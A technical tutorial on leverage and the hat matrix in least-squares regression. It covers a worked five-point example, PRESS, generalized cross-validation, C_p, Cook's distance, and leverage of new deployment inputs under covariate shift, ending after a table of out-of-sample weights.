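# Leverage and the hat matrix: which training examples a model's fit depends on, and whether that predicts failure on shifted data

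## Least squares, the hat matrix and leverage

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from measured inputs, such as its size and age. It fits a straight line (or, with several inputs, a flat surface) as closely as possible to the outcomes of recorded cases, then uses it to predict outcomes for new cases. Some recorded cases affect the line more than others. Changing the price of an ordinary-sized house would hardly move the line, because the data contain many similar houses. A mansion ten times the size of any other house in the data can tilt the line almost alone. Statisticians measure this difference with leverage, a number between 0 and 1 for each recorded case. They take it from the hat matrix, a table of how much each prediction depends on each recorded outcome.

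Since the late 1970s, analysts have used leverage mostly to find data points worth checking. It might also help predict where a model will be wrong on new cases. Leverage can be computed from the inputs alone, which are usually available at once, while the outcome comes much later, if ever. A lender, for example, sees an applicant's income today and learns about repayment years afterwards. Whether leverage predicts errors depends on where the errors come from.

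### Noise, bias and variance

The recorded cases are the training data. Let n be their number, and let example i have a row of inputs x_i and an outcome y_i. A linear model with k coefficients predicts x_i b, where b is the column of coefficients. Usually the first entry of every x_i is a constant 1, and its coefficient is then the intercept, the height of the line where all the other inputs are zero. The standard theory assumes that the outcomes arise as

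y_i = x_i β + ε_i

where β holds the true, unknown coefficients and ε_i is noise. Noise covers everything that affects the outcome and that the inputs leave out, and it averages zero. The residual e_i is the observed outcome minus the model's fitted value. Least squares is the rule of choosing the b that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

Error on the examples used for fitting is in-sample error. Error on other examples is out-of-sample error, and it is what a user of the model cares about. Shalizi (2019), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, traces it to three sources, which for squared error simply add up at any given input:

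expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance

Even a perfect model would have some prediction error because of noise in the data. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many imagined training samples. It appears when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relation, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curve. Variance is how much the prediction varies from one training sample to the next, and it exists because a finite sample never gives exactly the right coefficients.

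In a small simulation, Shalizi drew twenty points from a parabola with added noise and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 9. In-sample error fell with every added degree, because a higher-degree polynomial can always reproduce a lower-degree one by setting the extra coefficients to zero. On twenty thousand fresh points from the same source, the quadratic did best. The flat line and the straight line could not follow the curve, an error called bias. The higher-degree polynomials had fitted the noise in the twenty training points, and their errors on new data were far larger than their in-sample errors.

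### Two ways for deployment data to differ

In that simulation the fresh points came from the same source as the training points. Deployment, the use of a finished model on new cases, rarely offers such a guarantee. The probability of seeing a given input together with a given outcome factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The distribution p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes which outcomes go with an input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes.

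Suppose an analyst fits a model of house prices, with air pollution among its inputs, on inner-city districts, and a bank applies it to rural ones, where the air is cleaner and the houses are larger. This is covariate shift if buyers value air and space in the same way in both places. If buyers everywhere come to care more about clean air, houses in the same district sell for a different price even though pollution there hasn't changed, and this is concept shift. Real changes often mix the two. The distinction matters here because the hat matrix is computed only from inputs, and a quantity computed only from inputs can show that new inputs lie far from the old ones but not that familiar inputs now lead to different outcomes.

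### From the least-squares solution to the hat matrix

Stack the n rows of inputs into a matrix X with n rows and k columns, and the outcomes into a column y. With a prime for the transpose, the sum of squared residuals is (y − Xb)'(y − Xb). At its minimum the derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives the so-called normal equations:

X'(y − Xb) = 0, or X'X b = X'y

If no column of X is a combination of the others, X'X has an inverse, and the solution is

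b = (X'X)^-1 X'y

Multiplying by X turns coefficients into fitted values:

ŷ = Xb = X(X'X)^-1 X'y = Hy, with H = X(X'X)^-1 X'

The n × n matrix H is called the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"). Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to John Tukey, who had introduced them to the technique about ten years earlier. They cite a 1975 paper by Peter Huber for the idea of looking in the design for sensitive points, where the outcome has a large effect on the fit.

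In a space with one axis per training example, the column y is a single point. The columns of fitted values that the model can produce, one for each choice of b, form a k-dimensional subspace. Least squares picks the point in that subspace nearest to y. At that point the column of residuals is perpendicular to every column of X, which is the condition the normal equations express. H is the matrix that projects y perpendicularly onto the subspace.

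For the user of a regression the rows of H matter more than the geometry. Written out, the fitted value for example i is

ŷ_i = h_i1 y_1 + h_i2 y_2 + … + h_in y_n

so row i lists the weights that this prediction puts on the training outcomes. The diagonal entry h_ii, usually shortened to h_i, is the weight on the example's own outcome, and this is the leverage. If y_i rises by one unit while everything else stays the same, ŷ_i rises by h_i. The relation is linear, so this holds exactly for changes of any size.

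### A worked example with five points

For example, suppose five training examples have inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and outcomes 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8. Both have a mean of 4. The inputs deviate from their mean by −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, and the squares of these deviations sum to 50. The products of the input and outcome deviations sum to 34. The slope is therefore 34/50 = 0.68 and the intercept is 4 − 0.68 × 4 = 1.28, so the fitted line is 1.28 + 0.68x.

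With one input and an intercept, the general formula for H reduces to

h_ij = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ(x_m − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean input and the sum runs over all training examples m. Carnegie Mellon's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, explains the two terms. A least-squares line always passes through the point of means, and every outcome has a 1/n share in the height of that point. The second term is the outcome's contribution through the slope. For an example whose input equals the mean this term is zero, and its outcome affects the height of the line but never its tilt.

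| Example | Input | Outcome | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.64 | −0.64 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.32 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 8.08 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The full hat matrix is:

| Weight on the outcome of: | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for example 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
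| Prediction for example 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Prediction for example 3 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Prediction for example 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction for example 5 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The prediction at input 4 is the average of all five outcomes. The prediction at input 10 depends mostly on the one outcome observed there, which has a weight of 0.92. Some weights are negative. For example, raising the outcome at input 1 by one unit tilts the line and lowers the fitted value at input 10 by 0.16.

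### Properties of the matrix

H is symmetric, because X'X is symmetric and transposing X(X'X)^-1 X' therefore leaves it unchanged. So the weight of outcome j in prediction i equals the weight of outcome i in prediction j, as the table shows.

H is also idempotent, which means that multiplying it by itself changes nothing:

H² = X(X'X)^-1 (X'X)(X'X)^-1 X' = X(X'X)^-1 X' = H

If an analyst refits the same model with the fitted values in place of the outcomes, the fitted values stay the same because they already lie on the line.

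Together these two facts give the most useful identity about leverage. The i-th diagonal entry of H² is the sum over j of h_ij h_ji, which by symmetry is the sum of h_ij². Since H² = H,

h_i = h_i1² + h_i2² + … + h_in²

The leverage of an example equals the sum of the squared entries in its row of the hat matrix. For the fifth example this is 0.0256 + 0.0016 + 0.0064 + 0.04 + 0.8464 = 0.92. Rohlfs (2022), in *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training*, interprets this sum as a measure of concentration, which is larger when a prediction depends on a few training cases than when many cases share the weight. This interpretation also makes sense for a new input, because it does not require the case to have an outcome in the training data.

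The tutorial *The Hat Matrix* proves the bounds as follows. One of the squares in the sum is h_i² and the others cannot be negative, so h_i ≥ h_i², which is possible only if h_i lies between 0 and 1. Hoaglin and Welsch interpret the two extremes. At h_i = 1, every other weight in the row must be zero, and the model passes exactly through the observation whatever its outcome. In effect, one coefficient is used up fitting this single example. At h_i = 0, the whole row is zero, so the fitted value is zero by construction. This happens to the example at input 0 when the analyst forces a line through the origin.

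With an intercept, the lower bound rises to 1/n because each row of H sums to 1. If all outcomes were equal to 1, a model with an intercept would fit them perfectly, so H turns a column of ones into a column of ones (*Residuals and Influence*, Johns Hopkins lecture notes). A point's leverage equals the sum of squares of its row, and the smallest sum of squares for n numbers that sum to 1 is 1/n, reached when every number is 1/n. Rohlfs lists the row sum of 1 without the condition that the model has an intercept, but the sum can differ from 1 without one. For a line through the origin fitted to the five inputs above, the weights for input 10 sum to 1.54.

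The leverages sum to k. A matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal, stays the same when the first factor of a product moves to the end, so the trace of X(X'X)^-1 X' equals the trace of (X'X)^-1 X'X. This second product is the k-by-k identity matrix, whose trace is k. In the five-point example, 0.38 + 0.28 + 0.22 + 0.20 + 0.92 = 2, one for the intercept and one for the slope. The total does not depend on the data, so when one example has more leverage, others must have less. UCSD Psychology's *Regression Diagnostics* shows this with 30 simulated examples, 29 with inputs scattered around zero and one with an input of 10. The distant example had a leverage of 0.82, and the other 29 leverages summed to 1.18, an average of about 0.04.

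The average leverage is thus k/n, which is small when examples far outnumber coefficients. When there are as many coefficients as examples, the leverages must sum to n while none exceeds 1, so all of them equal 1 and the model reproduces every training outcome. This would happen if a polynomial of degree 19, which has 20 coefficients, were fitted to Shalizi's twenty points.

### Distance from the centre of the data

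In the five-point example leverage grows with the squared distance of an input from the mean. With several inputs the same holds, for a suitable definition of distance. Let C be the sample covariance matrix of the inputs without the constant, computed with the divisor n − 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of example i from the mean x̄ is

MD_i² = (x_i − x̄) C^-1 (x_i − x̄)'

and for a model with an intercept

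h_i = 1/n + MD_i² / (n − 1)

Here C is the variance, 50/4 = 12.5, so the fifth example's squared distance is 36/12.5 = 2.88 and its leverage is 1/5 + 2.88/4 = 0.92, as before.

This distance differs from ordinary distance because the inverse of C stretches directions in which the training inputs vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot. An input can therefore have an ordinary value on each variable and still be far from the center, because the combination is rare. Hoaglin and Welsch illustrate this with ten wooden beams, whose strength they regress on specific gravity and moisture content. In most of the data, light beams are moist and heavy beams are dry. Beam 4 is light and dry, and although neither value is extreme, its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten. It stands apart on a plot of the two inputs. With five or ten inputs no such plot is possible, and the diagonal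 of H is a convenient way to find such cases.

Huber interpreted the reciprocal of the leverage, 1/h_i, as an equivalent number of observations. The fitted value ŷ_i is as precise as the average of 1/h_i independent measurements at the same input, assuming the noise is independent across examples and has the same variance σ² everywhere. The fitted value is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is σ² h_i. The average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m, and the two variances are equal when m = 1/h_i. In the five-point example, the prediction at input 4 is equivalent to five observations and the prediction at input 1 to about 2.6. The prediction at input 10 is equivalent to 1.09 observations, so it is barely more precise than the single outcome observed there.

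### Capacity to move the fit, and actual effect

The formula for H does not include the outcomes. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the example of regressions of economic mobility and Bigfoot sightings, which have the same leverages if they use the same inputs. Leverage therefore measures how far an example's outcome could move the fit, not whether it did.

The fifth example can show both cases. If its outcome changes from 8 to 9, the least-squares line becomes 1 + 0.80x, the same line that the other four examples give on their own, so the example has no effect on the fit. If its outcome changes to 3, the line becomes 2.68 + 0.08x, which is almost flat. Its leverage is 0.92 throughout. For comparison, lowering the fourth example's outcome by the same five units, from 4 to −1, lowers the whole line by one unit and leaves the slope at 0.68.

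The Carnegie Mellon notes illustrate this with a cloud of points whose fitted slope is 1.96. Adding a point far outside the cloud in both coordinates, but in line with it, changed the slope to 2.00. Adding a point whose input and outcome were each quite typical, but unusual in combination, changed it to 1.69.

In real data, high-leverage points often have no notable effect on the fit. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, examined a regression of house prices in 506 Boston-area census tracts, which two economists had built to estimate what households would pay for cleaner air. The regression has 14 coefficients, so the average leverage is 0.028. Twenty-six tracts had more than twice that. Welsch also computed how far deleting each tract would move its fitted value, in units of that value's standard error. By Welsch's threshold, 10 of the 26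 high-leverage tracts had a notable effect on the fit. The tract with the highest leverage, number 381 in the Charlestown district of Boston, also had the largest effect. The tract with the largest residual, number 372, was not among the 26.

Beams 1 and 6 have residuals of nearly the same size, −0.444 and 0.450, but beam 1 has a leverage of 0.418 and beam 6 has 0.148, the lowest of the ten beams. Hoaglin and Welsch found that removing beam 6 changed the coefficients only about a quarter as much as removing beam 1. A point with a given residual changes the fit more when its leverage is high, so the standard measures of a point's actual effect, such as Cook's distance, combine residual and leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to look at the two separately, and they warned against discarding points automatically. An extreme input often carries most of the information about a slope, and deleting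 it may lose precision that the rest of the data can't supply.

### When is leverage high?

Hoaglin and Welsch proposed paying particular attention to examples with h_i above 2k/n, twice the average, because "experience suggests" that this is a reasonable rule of thumb. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch adopted the same cut-off in their 1980 book on regression diagnostics, and software manuals such as SAS's *Hat Matrix Diagonal* include it. Other practitioners use three times the average, which flags fewer examples.

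Neither multiple follows from a theorem about when a point does harm. Hoaglin and Welsch also give the distribution of leverage for Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs, which shows that the share of ordinary examples above 2k/n depends on the number of inputs. In a large sample, the share is about 8 percent with one input and about 2 percent with ten. In small samples, a threshold can exceed 1, the largest possible leverage, so that no example can be flagged. In the five-point example, k/n = 0.4, so the fifth example exceeds twice the average (0.8), but no example could exceed three times the average (1.2).

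A cut-off relative to the average also does not show whether the average itself is high. Hoaglin and Welsch work out the leverages for a two-way table with one observation per cell, using a model with an effect for each row and each column. Because the design is balanced, the leverages are all equal, and in a table of three rows and four columns they are 0.5. The rule flags none of them, although each fitted value is worth the equivalent of only two observations. Huber preferred a fixed scale and advised reducing the influence of examples with leverage above a bound somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, which corresponds to between five and two equivalent observations. The two approaches give very different lists in the Boston data, where 26 of the 506 tracts exceed twice the average but only tract 381, at 0.295, exceeds 0.2. Its fitted value is worth 3.4 observations.

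Unusual examples can also mask each other, whichever cut-off is used. If r training examples have identical inputs, their rows in H are identical and each row contains the same leverage r times. It follows that h_i ≥ r h_i², so no leverage in the group can exceed 1/r, a bound also given in lecture notes from Dalhousie University. Adding a second example at input 10 to the five-point data reduces the leverage there from 0.92 to 0.48. Twice the average is now 0.67, so neither distant example exceeds it, though together they still determine nearly all of the slope. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* cites Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren's finding that neither leverage nor the classical Mahalanobis distance is entirely safe for detecting such points. A group of distant examples shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance in its own direction, so its members look closer to the centre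 than they are.

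## Why training error is too low, and how PRESS corrects it

In the five-point example, the fitted line misses the outcome at input 10 by only 0.08. The leverage there is 0.92, so the line would have passed close to almost any outcome, and the small residual is weak evidence that it predicts well at that input. Every other training outcome also pulls the fit towards itself, though less strongly, so the residuals are smaller than the errors the model will make on new outcomes. Leverage gives the exact size of this effect.

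### The gap for a single example

Assume that the model is correct and that the noise is independent across examples, with variance σ². H leaves Xβ unchanged, so the residuals depend only on the noise:

e = y − Hy = (I − H)ε

where I is the identity matrix. For example i this means

e_i = (1 − h_i) ε_i − Σ_{j≠i} h_ij ε_j

Because the noise terms are independent, the expected square is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − h_i)² plus the sum of h_ij² over the other examples. The squares in row i of H add up to h_i, so that last sum equals h_i − h_i², and the total simplifies to

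expected squared residual in training = (1 − h_i) σ²

Now suppose a fresh outcome arrives at the same input, with its own noise ε_i*. The prediction stays the same, and the error is ε_i* − Σ_j h_ij ε_j. The fresh noise is independent of everything in the fit, so nothing cancels:

expected squared error on a fresh outcome = (1 + h_i) σ²

The expected squared error is 2h_i σ² higher on a fresh outcome than in training. Half of this gap arises because the model fits some of the training noise, which lowers the training error, and half because the fitted noise makes predictions of fresh outcomes less accurate. Rohlfs calls the cause "forbidden knowledge" because the coefficients contain noise from the outcomes that the analyst uses to judge them. At input 10 in the example, the expected squared error is 0.08σ² in training and 1.92σ² on a fresh outcome, 24 times as much. At input 4, where the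 leverage is 0.20, the ratio is 1.5.

Rohlfs derives these results for noise whose variance differs from example to example. The results then hold for the sum over the training set but not for each example separately, because every residual also contains some of the other examples' noise. The total gap is largest when the examples with high leverage are also the noisy ones.

### C_p and the optimism theorem

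Since the leverages sum to k, the average gap over the training set is 2σ²k/n. Adding it to the training error gives an estimate of the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs. This is the C_p statistic, which Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, described as a tool for comparing regressions that use different subsets of the inputs:

C_p = RSS/n + 2 s² k/n

RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and s² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually RSS/(n − k) from the largest model being compared. In the five-point example, RSS is 0.88, so the mean squared training error is 0.176, s² is 0.88/3 = 0.293, and C_p is 0.411. Mallows used a different scale, RSS/s² − n + 2k, which is about k for a model without bias.

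Mallows advised against simply choosing the model with the lowest value. With uncorrelated inputs and a large sample, that rule keeps every coefficient whose estimate exceeds about 1.4 standard errors. The worst case occurs when every true coefficient is about 1.9 standard errors from zero. The rule then discards many useful inputs, and the expected squared error of the predicted means is 65 percent higher than if the analyst had kept every input.

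The correction extends well beyond least squares. Take any rule that turns training outcomes into predictions ŷ_i, and compare the squared error on a fresh outcome y_i* with the squared error on the training outcome y_i. When both squares are multiplied out, the ŷ_i² terms cancel, and y_i² and y_i*² have the same expectation. Only the cross terms remain, and they come to twice the covariance of y_i and ŷ_i. Averaging over the training set gives

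expected gap = (2/n) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

This is Efron's optimism theorem. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points out that the theorem needs no assumption about the fitting rule. The gap depends on how strongly each outcome affects its own prediction. In least squares the covariance is h_i σ², which gives C_p again. The sum of the covariances divided by σ² is called the effective degrees of freedom of a fit, the number of free parameters it behaves as if it had. This is k for least squares and n for any model that reproduces every training outcome.

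*How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) applied the idea to yes-or-no outcomes. One example used 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. A logistic regression modeled the probability of success with two coefficients, an intercept and one for the distance of the kick. It mispredicted 31 of the attempts, and Efron estimated that this error rate was 1.2 percentage points too low. On a random subset of 20 attempts, the model mispredicted 8, and Efron estimated that the error rate was 6.6 points too low.

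### The leave-one-out residual

C_p adds one correction for the whole training set. A more direct approach is to fit the model without example i, predict that example's outcome, and record the error. Doing this for every example ordinarily requires n separate fits. Least squares requires only one, because the Sherman-Morrison formula can be used to update the inverse of a matrix after adding or subtracting the product of a column and a row.

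Write A for X'X. Deleting example i turns A into A − x_i'x_i and X'y into X'y − x_i'y_i. The formula gives the new inverse:

(A − x_i'x_i)^-1 = A^-1 + A^-1 x_i' x_i A^-1 / (1 − h_i)

The leverage appears in the denominator because x_i A^-1 x_i' is h_i. Multiplying this inverse by X'y − x_i'y_i gives the coefficients without example i. Since A^-1 X'y is b and x_i b is ŷ_i, the product is

b_(i) = b − A^-1 x_i' y_i + A^-1 x_i' (ŷ_i − h_i y_i) / (1 − h_i)

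Over the common denominator 1 − h_i, the terms in h_i y_i cancel:

b_(i) = b − A^-1 x_i' e_i / (1 − h_i)

The prediction for example i from this reduced fit is therefore

x_i b_(i) = ŷ_i − h_i e_i / (1 − h_i)

Subtracting it from y_i leaves e_i + h_i e_i/(1 − h_i), which is the leave-one-out residual:

e_(i) = e_i / (1 − h_i)

The same result follows more quickly from the definition of leverage. Suppose the analyst keeps example i but replaces its outcome with the prediction from the other examples. The point now lies on the line fitted to those examples, so it has no effect on the fit and its residual is zero. Restoring the original outcome changes it by e_(i), which changes the fitted value by h_i e_(i). The original residual e_i is the difference between these two changes, (1 − h_i) e_(i).

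The line fitted to the other four examples, 1 + 0.80x, predicts 9 for the fifth example, whose outcome is 8. The leave-one-out residual is therefore −1.0, and the formula gives the same value, −0.08/0.08 = −1.0. When h_i is exactly 1, the formula gives 0/0, because the other examples cannot determine all the coefficients.

### PRESS and generalized cross-validation

PRESS, the predicted residual error sum of squares, adds up the squares of the leave-one-out residuals:

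PRESS = Σ (e_i / (1 − h_i))²

Rohlfs credits PRESS to two papers by David Allen, from 1971 and 1974. Dividing PRESS by n gives the leave-one-out form of cross-validation, or testing a model on data not used to fit it.

| Example | Input | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Share of training error | Share of PRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
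| 2 | 2 | −0.64 | 0.28 | −0.89 | 46.5% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 10 | −0.08 | 0.92 | −1.00 | 0.7% | 39.1% |

PRESS is 2.554 and PRESS/n is 0.511, almost three times the training error of 0.176. The fifth example contributes almost nothing to the training error but more than any other example to PRESS.

PRESS is unstable in small samples because it can depend heavily on one point. Efron's *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) fits a fourth-degree polynomial to 20 simulated points. The training error was 1.99 and the true error at the training inputs was 2.40, but the leave-one-out estimate was 3.59, and a single point contributed 40 percent of that estimate.

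Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage in the formula with the average leverage, k/n:

GCV = (RSS/n) / (1 − k/n)²

Craven and Wahba introduced generalized cross-validation (GCV) for choosing how strongly to smooth a curve when the noise variance is unknown. *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (Golub, Heath and Wahba, 1979) derives it as PRESS on rotated data. Rotating the n-dimensional space of outcomes mixes the examples into n artificial ones. This changes the leverages and PRESS, but not the coefficients or the sum of squared residuals. One rotation makes all the leverages equal, and PRESS on the data rotated this way is GCV.

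Golub and colleagues studied ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and has its own version of the hat matrix. If that matrix is diagonal, each prediction depends only on the example's own outcome, so the leave-one-out prediction is zero however strong the penalty is. PRESS then can't be used to choose the penalty. They also tested a problem close to numerical breakdown, with 21 observations and 10 coefficients. In the four runs with the least noise, generalized cross-validation (GCV) selected a penalty whose squared error was within 10 percent of the lowest possible, while PRESS selected one whose error was at least 48,000 times the lowest possible. They stressed that this was a single example, and in some of the noisier runs PRESS did about as well as GCV.

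For the five points GCV is 0.176/0.36 = 0.489, close to PRESS/n, but it weights the examples differently. GCV equals an average of the squared leave-one-out residuals in which example i has weight ((1 − h_i)/(1 − k/n))². For the fifth example this weight is 0.018, so its leave-one-out error of −1.0 adds little to GCV. This weighting makes GCV more stable, but it also discards the information about which inputs the model has trouble predicting from the rest of the data.

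### Cook's distance

Leave-one-out residuals measure how badly the other examples predict a given outcome. A related question is how much the fit itself would change without that example. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed this measure:

D_i = (t_i² / k) · h_i / (1 − h_i)

Here t_i is the studentized residual, e_i divided by its standard error s√(1 − h_i). Substituting the deletion formula gives D_i = h_i e_(i)² / (k s²), so Cook's distance is the leverage times the squared leave-one-out residual, divided by the number of coefficients and the estimated noise variance. It also equals the sum of the squared changes in all n fitted values when example i is deleted, divided by k s².

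For the fifth example, D is 0.92 × 1.0 / (2 × 0.293) = 1.57, the largest of the five. D is only 0.38 for the second example and 0.29 for the third, although their studentized residuals are about 1.4 in size, compared with 0.52 for the fifth. Cook judged the size of D by comparing it with the confidence region for the coefficients. Deleting the fifth example moves the coefficients to the edge of their 66 percent region. Cook thought that a move to the edge of the 50 percent region might already be cause for concern, and that in an uncomplicated analysis, deleting any one example would leave the coefficients well within the 10 percent region.

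Cook illustrated his distance measure with a regression of US employment from 1947 to 1962 on six economic variables. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

Different combinations of residual and leverage can give the same Cook's distance, D. An example with a studentized residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.9 has the same D as one with a residual of 3 and a leverage of 0.5. Cook therefore recommended printing both components alongside D. Like leverage, D can miss groups of similar examples, because it is based on deleting only one example at a time.

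### Fresh outcomes and fresh inputs

C_p and PRESS estimate different errors. C_p estimates the error on new outcomes at exactly the training inputs, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment with the same doses. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call this fixed-X error and contrast it with random-X error, where each new case also has a new input, drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. Some authors call fixed-X error "in-sample", even though the outcomes are new. PRESS/n estimates random-X error with only a slight bias, which arises because each of its fits uses n − 1 examples instead of n.

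Rosset and Tibshirani prove that for least squares random-X error, averaged over training samples, is never smaller than fixed-X error. Both variance and bias contribute. The variance of the predictions at the training inputs averages σ²k/n. At fresh inputs the average is

(σ²/n) · trace( E[(X'X)^-1] E[X'X] )

where E denotes the average over training samples. If the two matrices inside the trace were inverses of each other, this would again be σ²k/n. But the average of an inverse is at least the inverse of the average, as with ordinary numbers: 1 and 3 average 2, whose inverse is 0.5, while 1 and 1/3 average 0.67. In practical terms, a training sample may happen to contain little variation in some direction, which leaves the coefficient for that direction imprecise. The training inputs rarely call on that coefficient. Fresh inputs may vary more in that direction, and then the imprecision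 matters. Rohlfs names this source of error "specialized training".

For normally distributed inputs with mean zero and a model without an intercept, the extra variance has an exact formula:

extra variance = σ² (k/n) (k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

It is negligible when examples far outnumber coefficients and large when they do not. The table gives the formula's expected values, in units of σ², for a correct model fitted to 100 training examples.

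| Coefficients | Training error | Fixed-X error | Random-X error | PRESS/n | GCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

In 1986, Efron classed GCV as nearly a member of the C_p family, and the two corrections agree when k/n is small. With 50 coefficients, though, GCV is close to random-X error and far above what C_p estimates. Rosset and Tibshirani explain that this happens because their random-X correction becomes almost the GCV formula when they estimate the noise variance from the residuals.

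A misspecified model also tends to have a larger bias at fresh inputs. In simulations with 100 examples and 50 input variables, where the true relation depended on the variables' absolute values, the additional bias at fresh inputs exceeded the bias at the training inputs. The variance formula was accurate for normal and uniform inputs but too low for heavy-tailed ones. PRESS doesn't need the formula. Given the training inputs, each example contributes a noise term σ²/(1 − h_i) to the expected value of PRESS, plus its squared bias divided by (1 − h_i)². Bias at a high-leverage input therefore counts for much more in PRESS than in the training error.

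This generality makes the estimate noisy. Efron's 1986 paper compared the methods in 20 trials, each fitting a straight line to 20 points. As an estimate of fixed-X error, C_p had a mean squared error of 0.35, while leave-one-out cross-validation had 1.60. For random-X error the figures were 1.71 and 1.47, so cross-validation was only slightly better.

### What PRESS assumes

PRESS treats each training example in turn as a stand-in for a future case, which works only if nothing in the model depended on the left-out example. The lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* give an example where this condition fails. They simulate 100 outcomes of pure noise with variance 1, together with 500 useless inputs. A stepwise search picks the 25 inputs that seem to help most, and the leave-one-out formula then gives an error of 0.217, although no model can have an expected error below 1. The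 estimate is too low because the search had already used every outcome, including the one left out of each final fit. A valid estimate would require repeating the search without each example in turn, which the leave-one-out formula doesn't do.

Even without leakage, PRESS estimates the average error of models fitted to similar samples, which may differ from the error of the particular model being evaluated. Efron (2021) tested a related form of cross-validation, which leaves out ten cases at a time, on 100 simulated sets of outcomes for 200 transplant patients. The estimates averaged 1.16, reasonably close to the average true error of 1.07. Across the 100 sets, however, the estimate tended to be lower when the true error was higher. The other estimates tested, including C_p-type corrections, had the same defect.

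The left-out examples must also resemble the cases the model will be used on. Dividing PRESS by n gives every training example equal weight, so 0.511 is a sensible forecast for the five-point line only if about one future case in five lies as far out as input 10. A single leave-one-out residual may not forecast the full model's error at that input. Without the fifth example, the line extrapolates from inputs 1 to 4, and its expected squared error at input 10 is 12.5σ². The line fitted to all five examples has an expected squared error of 1.92σ² on a fresh outcome there.

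Rohlfs notes that PRESS/n is informative only about the average out-of-sample case and doesn't identify which cases will have larger errors. Efron makes a similar point in a 2021 article, saying that calling C_p "insample" and cross-validation "outsample" is "dangerous terminology" if readers apply it to specific new inputs. In the article's 20-point example, the error at an input of 11 probably exceeds the cross-validation estimate of 3.59. That estimate is an average over the training distribution, so it stays the same whichever inputs arrive in deployment.

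## Leverage of a deployment case and the forecast of its error

PRESS gives a lender the same error estimate for any batch of new applications, even though the lender already has the applicants' details. The hat matrix can use those details, because a prediction's weights on the training outcomes depend only on the inputs.

### The out-of-sample hat matrix

Let X_o hold the inputs of m deployment cases, one per row. Their predictions are

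ŷ_o = X_o b = X_o(X'X)^-1 X'y = H_o y, with H_o = X_o(X'X)^-1 X'

The out-of-sample hat matrix, H_o, has a row for each deployment case and a column for each training example. Each row contains the weights on the training outcomes that produce the prediction for that case. If the model has an intercept, the weights in each row still sum to 1.

A deployment case has no outcome of its own in the training data, so H_o has no diagonal entry that could serve as its leverage. But the leverage of a training example also equals the sum of the squared weights in its row, and Rohlfs uses this sum as the definition for new cases. The row for an input x_0 is x_0(X'X)^-1 X'. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives

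h_0 = x_0(X'X)^-1 X'X (X'X)^-1 x_0' = x_0(X'X)^-1 x_0'

This is the formula for h_i with the new input in place of the training input. Leverage is also related to Mahalanobis distance in the same way, by h_0 = 1/n + MD_0²/(n − 1), where the mean and covariance still come from the training inputs.

Leverage can exceed 1 for a deployment case. The limit of 1 holds for training examples because the sum of squares includes the square of the example's own weight, and a new case has no such weight. The table shows three deployment inputs for the five-point line, whose training inputs were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

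| Deployment input | Weight on ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | h_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 12 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 20 | −0.76 | −0.44 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 5.32 |

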